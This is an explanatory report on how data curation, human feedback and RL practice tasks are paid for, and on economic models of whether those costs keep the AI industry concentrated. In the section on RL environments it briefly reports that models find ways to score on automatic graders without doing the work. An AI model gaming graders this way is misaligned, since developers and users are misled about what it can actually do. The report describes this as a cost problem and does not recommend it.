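# Data Curation and Human Feedback Costs as a Driver of Concentration in the AI Industry

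## What data curation and human feedback involve, and how concentration is measured

A large language model learns to produce text by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of writing. Before training, developers select, filter, deduplicate and mix this writing, a process called data curation. After training the model on this general text, they turn it into an assistant through further rounds of training, called post-training. Post-training uses example answers, judgments of the model's own answers, and practice tasks that a program can grade. Some of this material comes from annotation, which is paid human work to label, write, rank or correct training examples. Human feedback is the part of annotation in which people judge what a model has written.

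All of this costs money, and a few companies have far more than the rest. Whether data costs help keep the industry concentrated matters for both competition and safety. In post-training, a developer teaches a model what to refuse and whose instructions to follow. If only a few firms can pay for this, only their choices reach most users, and outsiders who want to study those choices depend on the same firms for access.

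A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm produces, while a marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. With training data, a "unit" can mean a training example or a customer. An expert's written answer that costs $50 is a marginal cost of enlarging the dataset. Once the dataset exists, that $50 is part of the product's fixed cost, because it stays the same whether the model has ten thousand users or ten million.

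### From web text to a trained model

Frontier developers, the companies that train models among the most capable of their day, keep most of their data work private. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose training data, code and intermediate versions anyone can download. The largest has 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which puts it well below the frontier. Its development is therefore a good guide to what a capable mid-sized model needs, but a weaker guide to what a leading model needs.

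The raw material is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The team took 104 of its periodic snapshots, the last from December 2024, and used software to extract the readable text. For part of the archive, they used text that an earlier open project had already extracted and posted. They then applied simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, non-English pages, pages that were too short or too long, and pages full of symbols or repetition. This left 38.8 billion of the original 252.6 billion documents.

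Removing exact duplicates cut the pool by 67%. A second pass compared compact fingerprints of the documents to find near-copies, such as one article on two sites with different footers, and a third pass removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more. That left 9.7 billion documents, about 4% of the original number.

Engineers write the filters and rented processors run them, without anyone reading the documents. One cleaned pool can serve many models, so the cost is fixed. The method is publicly known. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) applies the same sequence of extraction, rules and duplicate removal to newer snapshots, and *CuraWeb* (2026) found that deleting exact copies alone reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

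Quality filtering is the first step that involves human judgment, though only a small amount. Ettinger and colleagues trained a lightweight classifier to distinguish helpful questions and answers, drawn from existing public collections, from ordinary web text. They then scored the whole pool with it and sorted each of 24 topics into 20 quality tiers. A developer who lacks suitable examples can pay for some. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) used 5,000 hand-labeled Chinese passages to train a large model and left most of the sorting to a much smaller labeler. Labeling 5,000 passages costs the same regardless of the size of the corpus.

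Mixing means choosing how much of each topic and source a model is trained on. The Olmo team trained many tiny models, each with 30 million parameters and a different blend of data. They used about five models per topic or source, or about 120 for the 24 web topics. They then fitted a formula that predicts test performance from the blend and used it to search for the best one. On somewhat larger test models, the chosen web blend did worse than the natural proportions on only 13 of 54 tasks. The final mix came to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

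This step takes computing time and researchers' attention, and some of the work, including failed attempts, has to be repeated whenever the sources change. For a later stage that concentrates on harder material, the team tried 25 sources of mathematics in 80 test runs and kept five. Their published estimate of $2.75 million in computing for the 32-billion-parameter model covers only applying the finished recipe. It leaves out salaries and the experiments on smaller models that produced the recipe, which included much of the curation work.

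### Written examples

A model that has only been through this process continues text, so it may respond to a question by answering it or by adding more questions. Developers usually fix this by fine-tuning the model on written examples, each pairing a request with a good response.

This step originally relied on people. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a screening test to hire 40 contractors, who wrote example answers. The dataset contained about 13,000 requests. The cost of this work rises in proportion to the number of examples, because twice as many answers take twice as many hours.

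Olmo 3 used over 2.2 million examples, more than a nonprofit could afford if it paid people by the hour to write them. The team gathered requests mostly from public collections and had other models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, write most of the responses. Both are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it reduces the cost of an example to the cost of running a model. The responses also carried over traits of the models that wrote them, so Ettinger and colleagues had to filter out those that named other developers, along with reasoning that reflected Chinese political values.

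*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats this change as general. Lambert, who also worked on Olmo 3, writes that models became far better than people at producing such answers within a year or two of the first chatbots. Human work has moved toward writing the requests and toward problems at the edge of what models can do. These problems are harder to write, and the people who can write them cost more.

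### One comparison, worked through

Many qualities of a good answer are easier to recognize than to write down, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, and the model produces two answers. Answer A recommends blotting, cold water and a test on a hidden corner, while answer B recommends bleach, which damages wool. An annotator reads both and picks A. She only has to judge which answer is better, so she does not have to write anything, and A does not have to be perfect.

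A second model, the reward model, learns to predict such choices. It is usually a language model with its last layer changed so that it returns a single number, a score, for any request and answer. The standard way to link scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.368, and the probability is 1/1.368, or about 73%. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters.

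Training then penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the annotator picked. Since she picked A, the penalty is −ln(0.73), about 0.31, and training pushes the two scores a little further apart. If she had picked B, the penalty would have been about 1.31, and training would have pushed the scores harder in the other direction.

After training on many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no person has seen. The language model then writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on about 33,000 requests, then ran the reinforcement learning stage on another 31,000 without human labels. They point out that the process captures the preferences of a specific group, mostly their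 contractors and researchers.

Developers pay for each comparison but can reuse it many times through the reward model. As the language model changes, its answers become less like the ones annotators compared, so developers pay for new comparisons for later models. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting fresh comparisons on the current best model. Lambert sketches a small vendor contract as six weeks of weekly batches, in which the buyer should expect to discard much of the early material.

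Olmo 3 again shows how to collect preference data without human annotators. The team built 200,000 pairs, taking the preferred answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family, on the assumption that the larger model usually does better. They trained directly on the pairs, with no separate reward model. The contrast between the answers mattered more than the quality of the preferred ones. At that stage, training Olmo 3 to imitate the larger model's responses made it worse, while training it on the difference between strong and weak responses improved it.

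### Tasks with automatic graders

The newest kind of data purchase is the RL environment, a simulated workspace where a model can practice tasks. It consists of the workspace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a folder of software code, and the actions the model can take there. Each task has an instruction and a grader, usually a program, that scores the result. For example, the instruction might be "Make a table of revenue by region from this sheet," and the grader might be a script that checks the table against a reference solution.

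The model tries each task several times, and training favors the attempts that beat the average. In Olmo 3's version, an attempt's credit is its reward minus the mean reward for all attempts at that task. If a pass is worth 1 and a failure 0, two passes in eight attempts give a mean of 0.25, so each pass gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt gets zero credit and the model learns nothing from the task.

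Because of that arithmetic, models need harder tasks as they improve, and building those tasks adds to the cost. Before training its 7-billion-parameter model, the Olmo team dropped every task that the model already solved in more than five of eight tries. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people at environment startups and AI developers for the research group Epoch AI, heard that a team might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

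Olmo 3 used about 105,000 prompts, again largely from public collections. Its graders were a math checker, test cases for code, scripts that check whether an answer follows explicit constraints, and another language model for open conversation. Frontier developers buy more elaborate material. According to Barber and Denain, its builders include specialized startups, older annotation firms, developers' own staff, and software companies that know their own products best. The fixed cost of building a copy of an office program can be spread across hundreds of tasks. But a coding environment often holds only one task, and each task typically costs hundreds of dollars or more.

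Two founders told Barber and Denain that buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use, so a small developer can save a lot by accepting non-exclusive access. The interviewees also stressed that good tasks are hard to make, because models find ways to score without doing the work, and each loophole takes another round of repairs. Many of the interviewees sell environments, so they have reason to stress the difficulty, but researchers on the buying side also complained about loopholes.

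### Measuring concentration in three markets

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. It is commonly measured by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. For shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Four equal firms would give 2,500, so the index rises when shares are more unequal as well as when there are fewer firms. A monopoly gives the maximum, 10,000. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* classifies markets from 1,000 to 1,800 as moderately concentrated and those above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

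A concentration figure means little without a defined market, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the federal merger guidelines, ties the calculation to a "relevant market". Discussions of AI data often treat three separate markets as one.

- **Frontier models.** Developers sell access to their models to people and businesses.
- **Data vendors.** Companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing recruit annotators or build RL environments, and sell the results to developers.
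- **Annotators' labor.** People sell their time to vendors, or directly to developers.

One of these markets can be concentrated while another is competitive. A dominant vendor could raise prices for every developer, while competition among many vendors would lower them and help newcomers. In the labor market, the concern is monopsony, a buyer's power to hold down the price it pays. Here that price is annotators' wages, so monopsony makes data cheaper for the buyer that has it. When a developer moves annotation in-house, the spending is no longer part of the vendor market but remains a cost of making models.

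The choice of measure matters even within the first market. Revenue shares leave out most use of open-weight models, which people can run without paying the developer and which may still hold down the leaders' prices. A high index also does not identify the cause of concentration, since chips, talent, distribution and brand could each produce an index of 3,000 even if data cost nothing.

### The question as a comparison

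A barrier to entry is a cost or obstacle that a newcomer faces and an established firm either does not face or bears more easily. Data costs are a barrier only if the same required spending burdens a small developer more than a large one and the small developer cannot avoid it.

If a competitive model requires $20 million of data, that cost is 1% of sales for a firm with $2 billion in revenue and half of sales for a firm with $40 million. Firms may also pay different prices. Lambert reports that vendors short of capacity favor large budgets and influential brands, so a new entrant may struggle to get data quickly, although vendors often discount the first batches. He adds that few organizations have the staff and systems to make full use of human data. A newcomer has to build these too, at a cost beyond what it pays vendors.

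The disagreement is over the second condition, and depends on what "required" means. Olmo 3 reached its level with public web text, public prompts and answers from other developers' models. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same stages carried out on AMD chips, with the data mixtures also published, which lowers costs for later developers. At that level, a developer can avoid most payments to annotators. But some of the savings were possible only because other companies had already trained stronger models and let people use their outputs. A developer that wants to overtake those companies has no stronger model to draw on, and may have to buy the hard tasks and expert judgments that the leaders buy.

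## Economic models of data costs and firm size

Economists have two models that lead to very different predictions about how many firms can survive. In the first, which fits developers content to follow the leaders, the cost of entry is fixed, so a growing market makes room for more firms. In the second, which fits developers trying to overtake the leaders, firms choose how much to spend on being better than their rivals. That spending grows with the market and can leave little room for other firms.

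### How size can make data cheaper

The most familiar advantage of size is economies of scale, in which a large firm spreads a fixed cost, such as an annotation budget, over more sales. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides a developer's costs into a large fixed cost for training on general text, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each area of use, which includes annotators' pay, and a low cost for each answer. With this cost structure, the firm with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer.

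A company gains an economy of scope when it reuses one input in several products. Korinek and Vipra point out that a single model can edit prose, plan holidays, check code and give health advice. A company that sells all of these can spread the cost of a dataset across them, while a startup with one product has to recover the whole cost from that product. The advantage is smaller where the useful data is specialized and already held by others. For example, a hospital group can adapt a general model using its own treatment records, and a manufacturer can use records of its own machines, data that no AI developer owns.

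Developers can also learn where a model fails from users' questions, corrections and abandoned tasks. If fixing those failures attracts more users, who then reveal more failures, an early lead can grow. In *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023), Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish between across-user learning, which improves the product for everyone, and within-user learning, which uses one person's history to improve the product for that person. An accountant whose assistant has learned how she likes her spreadsheets will find it hard to switch, even to a rival with just as many customers.

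Whether learning across users protects a leader depends on how quickly the gains from additional data shrink. Suppose quality rises by one point each time the number of conversations doubles. A leader with eight million conversations is three points ahead of a follower with one million, but the next million conversations add one point for the follower and only 0.17 points for the leader. Korinek and Vipra cite work by Joshua Gans showing that, when the gains shrink fast enough, such learning can favor the firm that is behind. They also judge that user data is not the main source of quality gains in language models.

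The last advantage comes from contracts and ownership. Data is nonrival, so one firm can use it without leaving less for others. If a set of graded tasks costs $1 million to build, ten developers could share it for $100,000 each, but they would spend $10 million in total if each built its own. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), argue that firms may hoard data anyway because they fear that a rival will use it to displace them. Society then loses uses that would have cost almost nothing. They propose letting people own the data about themselves, since people would gain from selling it to many firms. Their proposal suits location histories and medical records better than annotation, which a developer commissions for its own purposes.

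Some companies already own data that others cannot get. Korinek and Vipra note that Google, Meta and xAI train on material from their own or affiliated platforms, while data-rich companies restrict other developers' web crawlers. They cite a finding that 79% of US news sites had blocked OpenAI's crawlers. A developer that copied those pages before the block still has its copy, but a newcomer has to buy a license or do without. This is a barrier to entry in the strict sense, because the newcomer has to pay for data that the established firm got for free.

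### Entry at a given cost

John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains how costs like these limit the number of firms. A cost is sunk if a firm cannot recover it by leaving the market. It is exogenous if technology or regulation sets its size, so that a firm either pays it or stays out.

Suppose that customers spend a total of S on a product whatever its price, and that each firm must pay a fixed cost F to enter. The firms that enter then compete in the manner described by the French mathematician Cournot: each decides how much to sell, taking its rivals' quantities as given, and the price settles where customers buy the total. If N identical firms enter and each unit costs c to supply, the price comes out at c × N/(N − 1). The margin is then 1/N of the price. Each firm has sales of S/N, so its profit before the fixed cost is S/N times 1/N, or S/N². Firms keep entering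 until that profit only just covers F, which gives

N = √(S/F)

In a $10 billion market with a fixed cost of $100 million, the formula gives ten firms. Each sells $1 billion and keeps 10% of it, earning back the $100 million it spent to enter. A $40 billion market is four times as large but supports only 20 firms. Glenn Ellison (2022) explains the square root in a lecture at MIT: doubling both the customers and the firms would leave each firm with as many customers as before, but the extra competition would lower the price, and some firms could no longer cover their entry cost.

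In this model, lower data costs always help newcomers. Halving F to $50 million raises the number of firms from ten to about 14. Rising costs reduce the number of firms unless sales grow at least as fast. Korinek and Vipra report that spending on computing for frontier models had roughly tripled each year for 15 years. Under the formula, if costs triple each year, the number of firms stays the same if the market also triples, but falls by about 18% a year if the market only doubles. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether costs or the market will grow faster.

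Fierce price competition lowers the number of firms further. *Changing Industry Structure* (Duvall and Ford, 2001) adds a term φ that falls as price competition intensifies, so that N = √(φS/F). Cournot competition has φ = 1. If fiercer competition lowers φ to a quarter, the ten firms become five. In the extreme case, firms with identical products undercut one another until price equals the cost of supplying one more unit. No firm can then recover a fixed cost, so only one enters. Korinek and Vipra saw signs of this kind of competition in late 2024, when the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Low prices and many sellers are therefore weak evidence that the sellers will last, especially while investors are covering the losses.

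### Entry when firms choose what to spend

Many costs do not come with a set price. A drinks company decides how much to advertise, and a drug company decides how much research to pay for. Sutton called such costs endogenous, meaning that they result from competition itself. His model adds a step between entry and selling, in which each firm chooses its quality, u, and pays for it. Customers buy whichever product offers the most quality for its price. The total fixed outlay is

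F(u) = κ + (α/γ)(u^γ − 1)

Here κ is the cost of setting up at the basic quality level, u = 1, and α is the cost of a first small improvement. The exponent γ determines how steeply cost rises with quality. With γ = 4, doubling an already high quality multiplies the cost by about 16.

Now suppose one firm offers quality u while each of its N − 1 rivals offers v. Its profit before fixed costs is

S × [1 − (N − 1)/(1 + (N − 1)u/v)]²

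When u equals v, this is the S/N² of the simpler model. If the firm raises its quality 1% above its rivals', its profit rises by about 2(N − 1)²/N percent. Its outlay rises by about γ percent, once spending on quality is much larger than the setup cost. Competition leaves each firm with profits that just cover its outlay, so the two percentages apply to the same sum of money, and a firm has no reason to change its quality only when they are equal. Setting 2(N − 1)²/N equal to γ and dividing by two gives

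N + 1/N − 2 = γ/2

With γ = 4, the solution is N = 2 + √3, or about 3.7. Since the number of firms must be whole, the market supports three, because competition among four would push them to spend more than they earn.

Ten firms could not all survive in such a market. A 1% improvement would raise a firm's profit by about 16% and its spending by only 4%, so each firm would try to outspend the others. If they all did, their costs would rise without giving any of them an advantage. Some firms would leave, until the gain from another improvement no longer exceeded its cost.

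Market size does not appear in the last equation. In a larger market, firms gain more from having a better product, so they spend more on improving it, and that spending uses up the extra revenue that would otherwise have supported new entrants. The table compares this model with the earlier one, using the large-market value of 3.7 firms throughout.

| Market size | Fixed cost of $100 million | Firms choose quality, γ = 4 |
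|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10 firms, $100 million each | 3.7 firms, $0.7 billion each |
| $40 billion | 20 firms, $100 million each | 3.7 firms, $2.9 billion each |
| $160 billion | 40 firms, $100 million each | 3.7 firms, $11.5 billion each |

The number of firms in a large market of this kind also doesn't depend on the setup cost κ or the price α, so making data cheaper would not make room for newcomers. If the price of annotation halved, firms would buy more of it, but the number of firms would stay the same. That number does depend on the exponent γ. The market supports about 2.6 firms when γ is 2, 6.9 when it is 10, and almost 12 when it is 20. With a higher γ, the cost of further improvement rises faster, so outspending rivals stops being profitable sooner and more firms can survive.

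A market can have more firms early on than it will have later. Duvall and Ford explain that a small market follows the square-root rule until it is large enough for firms to start competing on quality. If the setup cost is high, the number of firms then keeps rising slowly toward its limit. If the setup cost is low, the market has already attracted more firms than it can keep, and the number falls as sales grow. In *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, Ford and Stern (2011) give figures for a case with γ = 2 that imply a modest fall from about 3.2 firms to 2.6, although the number of firms is usually expected to rise as a market grows.

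Ford and Stern also find that customers in their example keep gaining as the number of firms falls, because quality rises faster than price. So concentration that comes from competition on quality need not harm buyers. However, they measure customers' gains as quality divided by price, which gives no value to having a choice of suppliers.

Sutton's limit on the number of firms depends on customers caring a lot about quality. *Entry games and free entry equilibria* (Polo, 2019) shows this with a simpler model, in which the price is fixed and each firm's market share depends on its advertising spending raised to a power r. When r is 1 or less, customers respond weakly, and the number of firms keeps rising as the market grows. When r is above 1, the number of firms approaches r/(r − 1), which is five for r = 1.25 and three for r = 1.5. If data spending produces better benchmark scores that customers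 hardly notice, there may be no limit on the number of AI firms.

### Annotation and practice tasks

Cleaning web text by a published recipe is close to a given cost, because a rival's larger budget does not make the recipe more expensive to follow. The square-root model is a reasonable guide for a developer that is satisfied with the resulting data.

Spending on annotation and RL environments looks more like the quality spending Sutton describes. No technical minimum sets the budget, and developers buy more to get a better model. The tasks also become too easy as models improve, so developers have to keep buying harder ones.

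Because data loses value over time, the money spent on it is also hard to recover. If an entrant could resell its data on leaving, a large outlay would be much less risky. Polo describes the theory of contestable markets, in which the threat of entry alone keeps a monopolist's price down, provided that an entrant can undercut that price and recover its investment. American airline deregulation drew on this theory because an airline can move its planes to another route. By contrast, a set of coding tasks that today's models already pass has few buyers left.

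Still, the comparison with Sutton holds only if the spending buys an advantage that rivals lack. If a vendor sells the same tasks to every developer, all of their models improve together and no developer wins customers from the others. The tasks are then a given cost again, like a subscription that every developer has to pay. Developers escalate their spending only on data they can keep to themselves.

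Data is also only one of the things developers buy to improve quality. Suppose that doubling quality takes 16 times as much computing but only eight times as much data. As quality rises, data becomes a shrinking share of the total cost. In a large market, the cost of computing alone then caps the number of firms, and even free data would not raise that number. A concentrated industry with large data bills may therefore be concentrated for some other reason.

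### Why data may matter more at the frontier

*Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) presents the most detailed model of AI data markets. In it, each worker has a skill level between 0 and 1. A worker who uses an AI model can do everything that either she or the AI model could do alone, so her output is at least what the AI model could produce without her.

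Suppose the leader's model has a capability of 0.60, the follower's has 0.55, and running them costs nothing. The follower cuts its price to zero. A worker with a skill of 0.30 gains 0.25 from the free model and 0.30 from the better one. If the leader charges 0.04, she still nets 0.26, so she chooses the leader's model. The same is true for every worker below the follower's level. The leader can therefore capture the whole market with a small lead in capability, and can charge nearly as much as that lead of 0.05.

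On the supply side, He and colleagues value data by the computing it saves. A dataset that lets a developer reach its performance target with 20% less computing is worth $200,000 on a planned $1 million training run and $200 million on a $1 billion run. Computing costs increase ever more steeply as the target rises, so the value of good data does too. The researchers conclude that data is close to a commodity for modest models but a bottleneck at the frontier, where it can command a high price.

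In their model, buyers also know more than sellers. A developer can find out what a dataset is worth by training small test models on a sample, while the owner has only a rough idea. The developer can then pick out good datasets that their owners have underpriced. This suggests another advantage of size, since a small company with little spare computing power cannot run as many tests. But the model has only one buyer. If several developers could run the same tests, they would bid against one another, and owners would keep more of the value.

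The downstream half of the model assumes winner-take-all competition, which is too stark for the market developers face. In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra calculated that users would prefer the top-ranked model to the runner-up only about 55% of the time, and several companies were selling models at that level. The model by He and colleagues also implies that a firm gains nothing by offering a weaker AI model beside its best one, but developers routinely sell smaller models that are cheaper to run. Customers' needs differ, which leaves room for more than one seller. The supply-side result does not depend on winner-take-all competition, because it requires only that computing costs rise steeply with capability and that data reduces those costs.

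It was also written for training text that developers buy, such as a publisher's archive. Annotators produce data to order, so vendors know more about what they are selling, but the data's value should still depend on what the buyer wants its model to learn. A proof by an expert mathematician is worth little to a developer whose model can learn the same thing from a public collection.

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024), an earlier draft by Korinek and Vipra, used economies of scale and scope to forecast a similar split, with concentration among the most capable models and intense competition among less capable ones. By the November version, Korinek and Vipra had counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4. They attributed this number to the size of the expected rewards, and warned that digital platforms had gone through a similar period of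 losses before a few survivors came to dominate.

### Working data markets and the meaning of a barrier

Abbott and Marar, scholars at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, make the opposing case in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026). They treat the price of data as a capital cost like any other. A newcomer can scrape data, license it, buy it from a broker or generate it, and can raise the money from investors. By March 2024, Anthropic had raised $5 billion and the French developer Mistral $553 million. Abbott and Marar also object to the word "barrier", citing an argument by Geoffrey Manne and Dirk Auer that, since firms use data to improve their products, calling data a barrier would make every improvement by an established firm a barrier too.

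Abbott and Marar would call an entry cost a barrier only if it leaves consumers worse off than they would be under the policy meant to fix it. That is a sensible test for a court, but it does not show how concentrated a market will be. In Sutton's model, the market supports only three or four companies even though they compete hard and break no rules, and customers may well gain. Abbott and Marar themselves report that ChatGPT had 61.3% of chatbot use in December 2025. That share alone adds 3,758 points to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, about twice the US regulators' threshold for a highly concentrated market. New firms can keep entering such a market without making it much less concentrated.

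Abbott and Marar write that capital requirements do not block entry where capital markets work efficiently and without high levels of uncertainty, but investors in a new frontier developer face a great deal of uncertainty. They also argue that AI has weaker economies of scale than digital platforms because developers must keep testing and refining their models, which they class as a variable cost. This cost recurs but does not rise with each new customer, so a large firm still spends less on it per customer.

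Their argument that the right data matters more than the amount is stronger. Their example is a face-recognition system for a large American city, which would learn more from 100,000 varied faces than from a million faces of one sex or race. A newcomer with a narrow product can often afford the data it needs. In an April 2026 essay on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, Abbott applies this to legal research, medicine and manufacturing, where a customer's own records and a good fit with its working methods may matter more than general training data. He accepts that frontier training is expensive, but replies that antitrust law distinguishes a high cost from an unlawful barrier, and that the frontier is only one part of the market. He and the theorists of concentration therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, since both expect high costs at the frontier and more room for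 competitors behind it.

Abbott and Marar also argue that owners of data have an incentive to sell to large and small firms alike, because selling data to one buyer leaves it intact for the next. That incentive depends on the number of buyers. At the premium for exclusive use that Barber and Denain heard about, a vendor earns more by selling to everyone only if it expects more than four or five customers. It may have dozens for ordinary data but only a handful for the hardest tasks, which only frontier developers need, so a single exclusive sale of those tasks can bring in as much as selling to all of them. Abbott accepts that exclusive deals can sometimes harm competition, but adds that they can also pay for curation and labeling that nobody would otherwise fund.

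### What would have to be measured

The choice between these models depends first on the returns to extra data. In Sutton's model, a product is 10% better if customers would accept a 10% higher price for it. If doubling spending on quality lets a developer charge 19% more without losing customers, γ is 4 and the market supports about 3.7 firms. If it allows only 7% more, γ is 10 and the market supports almost seven. A developer could estimate data's contribution by training the same model with half, all and twice its usual annotation budget and offering each version to customers. Benchmark scores alone would not be enough, since customers may not pay more for a higher score.

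The share of data that is exclusive determines how much of a leader's budget a newcomer has to match. Suppose a leader spends $100 million on data, of which $80 million buys exclusive use at five times the shared price. If vendors offered everything on shared terms, a newcomer could buy the same data for $36 million: $16 million for the data that had been exclusive and $20 million for the rest. The data would also no longer give the leader an advantage, so the leader would have less reason to spend more the next year. Total spending on data, the figure most often in the news, does not separate exclusive from shared purchases.

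The value of exclusivity in turn depends on how quickly the benefits spread to followers. Staff change jobs, vendors build similar tasks for other clients, and competitors train on the leader's outputs. If new data earns a developer an extra $20 million a month while its lead lasts, a twelve-month lead justifies spending up to $240 million, and a three-month lead only $60 million. Faster spread therefore both limits the leader's spending and lowers followers' costs. An exclusive contract protects the leader only partly, because it covers the tasks but not the outputs of the model trained on them.

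## Estimates of what developers spend on data

Public figures for data spending come from vendors' reported sales, interviews with buyers and sellers, and developers' forecasts for investors, later obtained by journalists. Some estimates are several times the cost of computing and others are a tenth of it, mostly because they count different things. The ratio is high when data spending is compared with the computing cost of a single training run, and much lower when it is compared with everything a frontier developer spends on computing in a year.

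### Vendors' sales against final training runs

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimated that data labeling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing for that year's leading models. They added up the estimated revenues of annotation companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and compared the total with the reported costs of training top models released that year, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The training costs cover only the final run that produced each released model.

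The two totals don't cover the same work. Vendors' revenue covers data for every customer and purpose, including failed experiments, tests of finished models, and models that were never released. It excludes annotators whom developers hire directly, so the data total is too low in that respect. The computing total covers only the final runs of released models, a restriction Zhu and Kang disclose in their footnotes. Their conclusion that human data will be the bottleneck for AI progress if these trends continue needs a broader comparison.

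Their growth figure is weaker. They report that labeling costs rose by a factor of 88 from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs rose by a factor of 1.3. They attribute most of the increase in labeling costs to Mercor, a young company whose annualized revenue reportedly went from $1 million to $100 million, and they don't expect such growth to last. But Mercor's additional $99 million cannot explain an 88-fold rise in a total that includes Scale, which had sales of about $870 million in 2024. For the total to rise that much, Scale would have had to grow almost as fast as Mercor.

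The figure is more likely some average of the companies' growth rates. Suppose one vendor doubles its sales from $500 million to $1 billion while another goes from $1 million to $100 million. Their average growth factor is 51, but their customers' total spending has grown by a factor of only 2.2, from $501 million to $1.1 billion.

Zhu and Kang also estimate data costs for two models whose developers published details of their training. MiniMax-M1, from the Chinese developer MiniMax, used about $500,000 of computing and about 140,000 samples for reinforcement learning. At an assumed $100 per sample, the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a project that trained a model to write database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples. At the same price, the examples would cost $60,000, or about 167 times as much as the computing. Zhu and Kang add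 that the data would still cost more than the computing if their assumed price per sample were ten times too high.

The $100 is the price of a sample that a person labels by hand, and MiniMax did not report paying it. Its data would cost less than its computing if the average sample cost under $3.57. A developer that bought 5,000 samples at $100 and took the other 135,000 from free sources would pay that average. Free sources are plentiful at this level, as Olmo 3 showed. The $500,000 computing cost covers only the reinforcement learning, not the earlier training of the model that MiniMax started from.

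### The same comparison with all research computing

The 2024 data total can be roughly estimated from vendors' revenue. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) put Scale's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, well over the $870 million that Zhu and Kang cite, and Surge's more recent sales at close to $1 billion a year. With a little added for smaller vendors, the industry sold perhaps $2 billion to $2.5 billion of labeling in 2024. If that was 3.1 times the cost of the final training runs, the runs cost about $650 million to $800 million in total.

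Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development that year. The vendors' combined sales to all customers therefore equaled 40 to 50% of one developer's spending on research computing. If all other developers combined spent only as much as OpenAI, the share falls to 20 to 25%, which means data cost at most a quarter as much as computing, rather than three times as much.

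Epoch AI's $5 billion is an estimate based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which used projections for the last quarter of that year. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing whose cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion as spent in 2024. Without that adjustment, the total is $4 billion and the vendors' sales are 50 to 63% of it, far below 3.1 times.

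The final runs are such a small part of the total because developers use most of their research computing for other things. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI trained in 2024, used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which give a cost of about $390 million, or 8% of the $5 billion.

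The right denominator for judging how data costs affect entry depends on the developer. A developer trying to overtake the leaders has to pay for its own experiments, so its data spending should be compared with total research computing. A follower that applies a published recipe skips most of those experiments. Its data bill may then be large compared with its computing bill, as Zhu and Kang suggest, unless it gets most of its data without paying for it, as the Olmo team did.

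### The text that nobody paid for

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) reaches far higher ratios because it estimates what it would cost to hire people to write a model's training text from scratch. It assumes that a writer produces 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earns $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. That comes to about $2.14 per thousand words, $150 for a novel, and $2.1 billion for a trillion words.

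They applied this to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. In every case, writing the training text would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model. Their summary gives a range of 10 to 1,000 times, but their figure for DeepSeek-V3 is 6,000. Olmo 3's final data mix of 5.9 trillion tokens is about 4.4 trillion words, at the usual rough conversion of three-quarters of a word per token. By the same method, writing it would cost about $9.5 billion, compared with the $2.75 million in computing costs that the Olmo team reported for its largest model.

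Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low numbers. Their method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, while the publisher spent $32 million producing the 15th edition, before printing. The estimate is convincing as a lower bound on the cost of the labor that went into the text.

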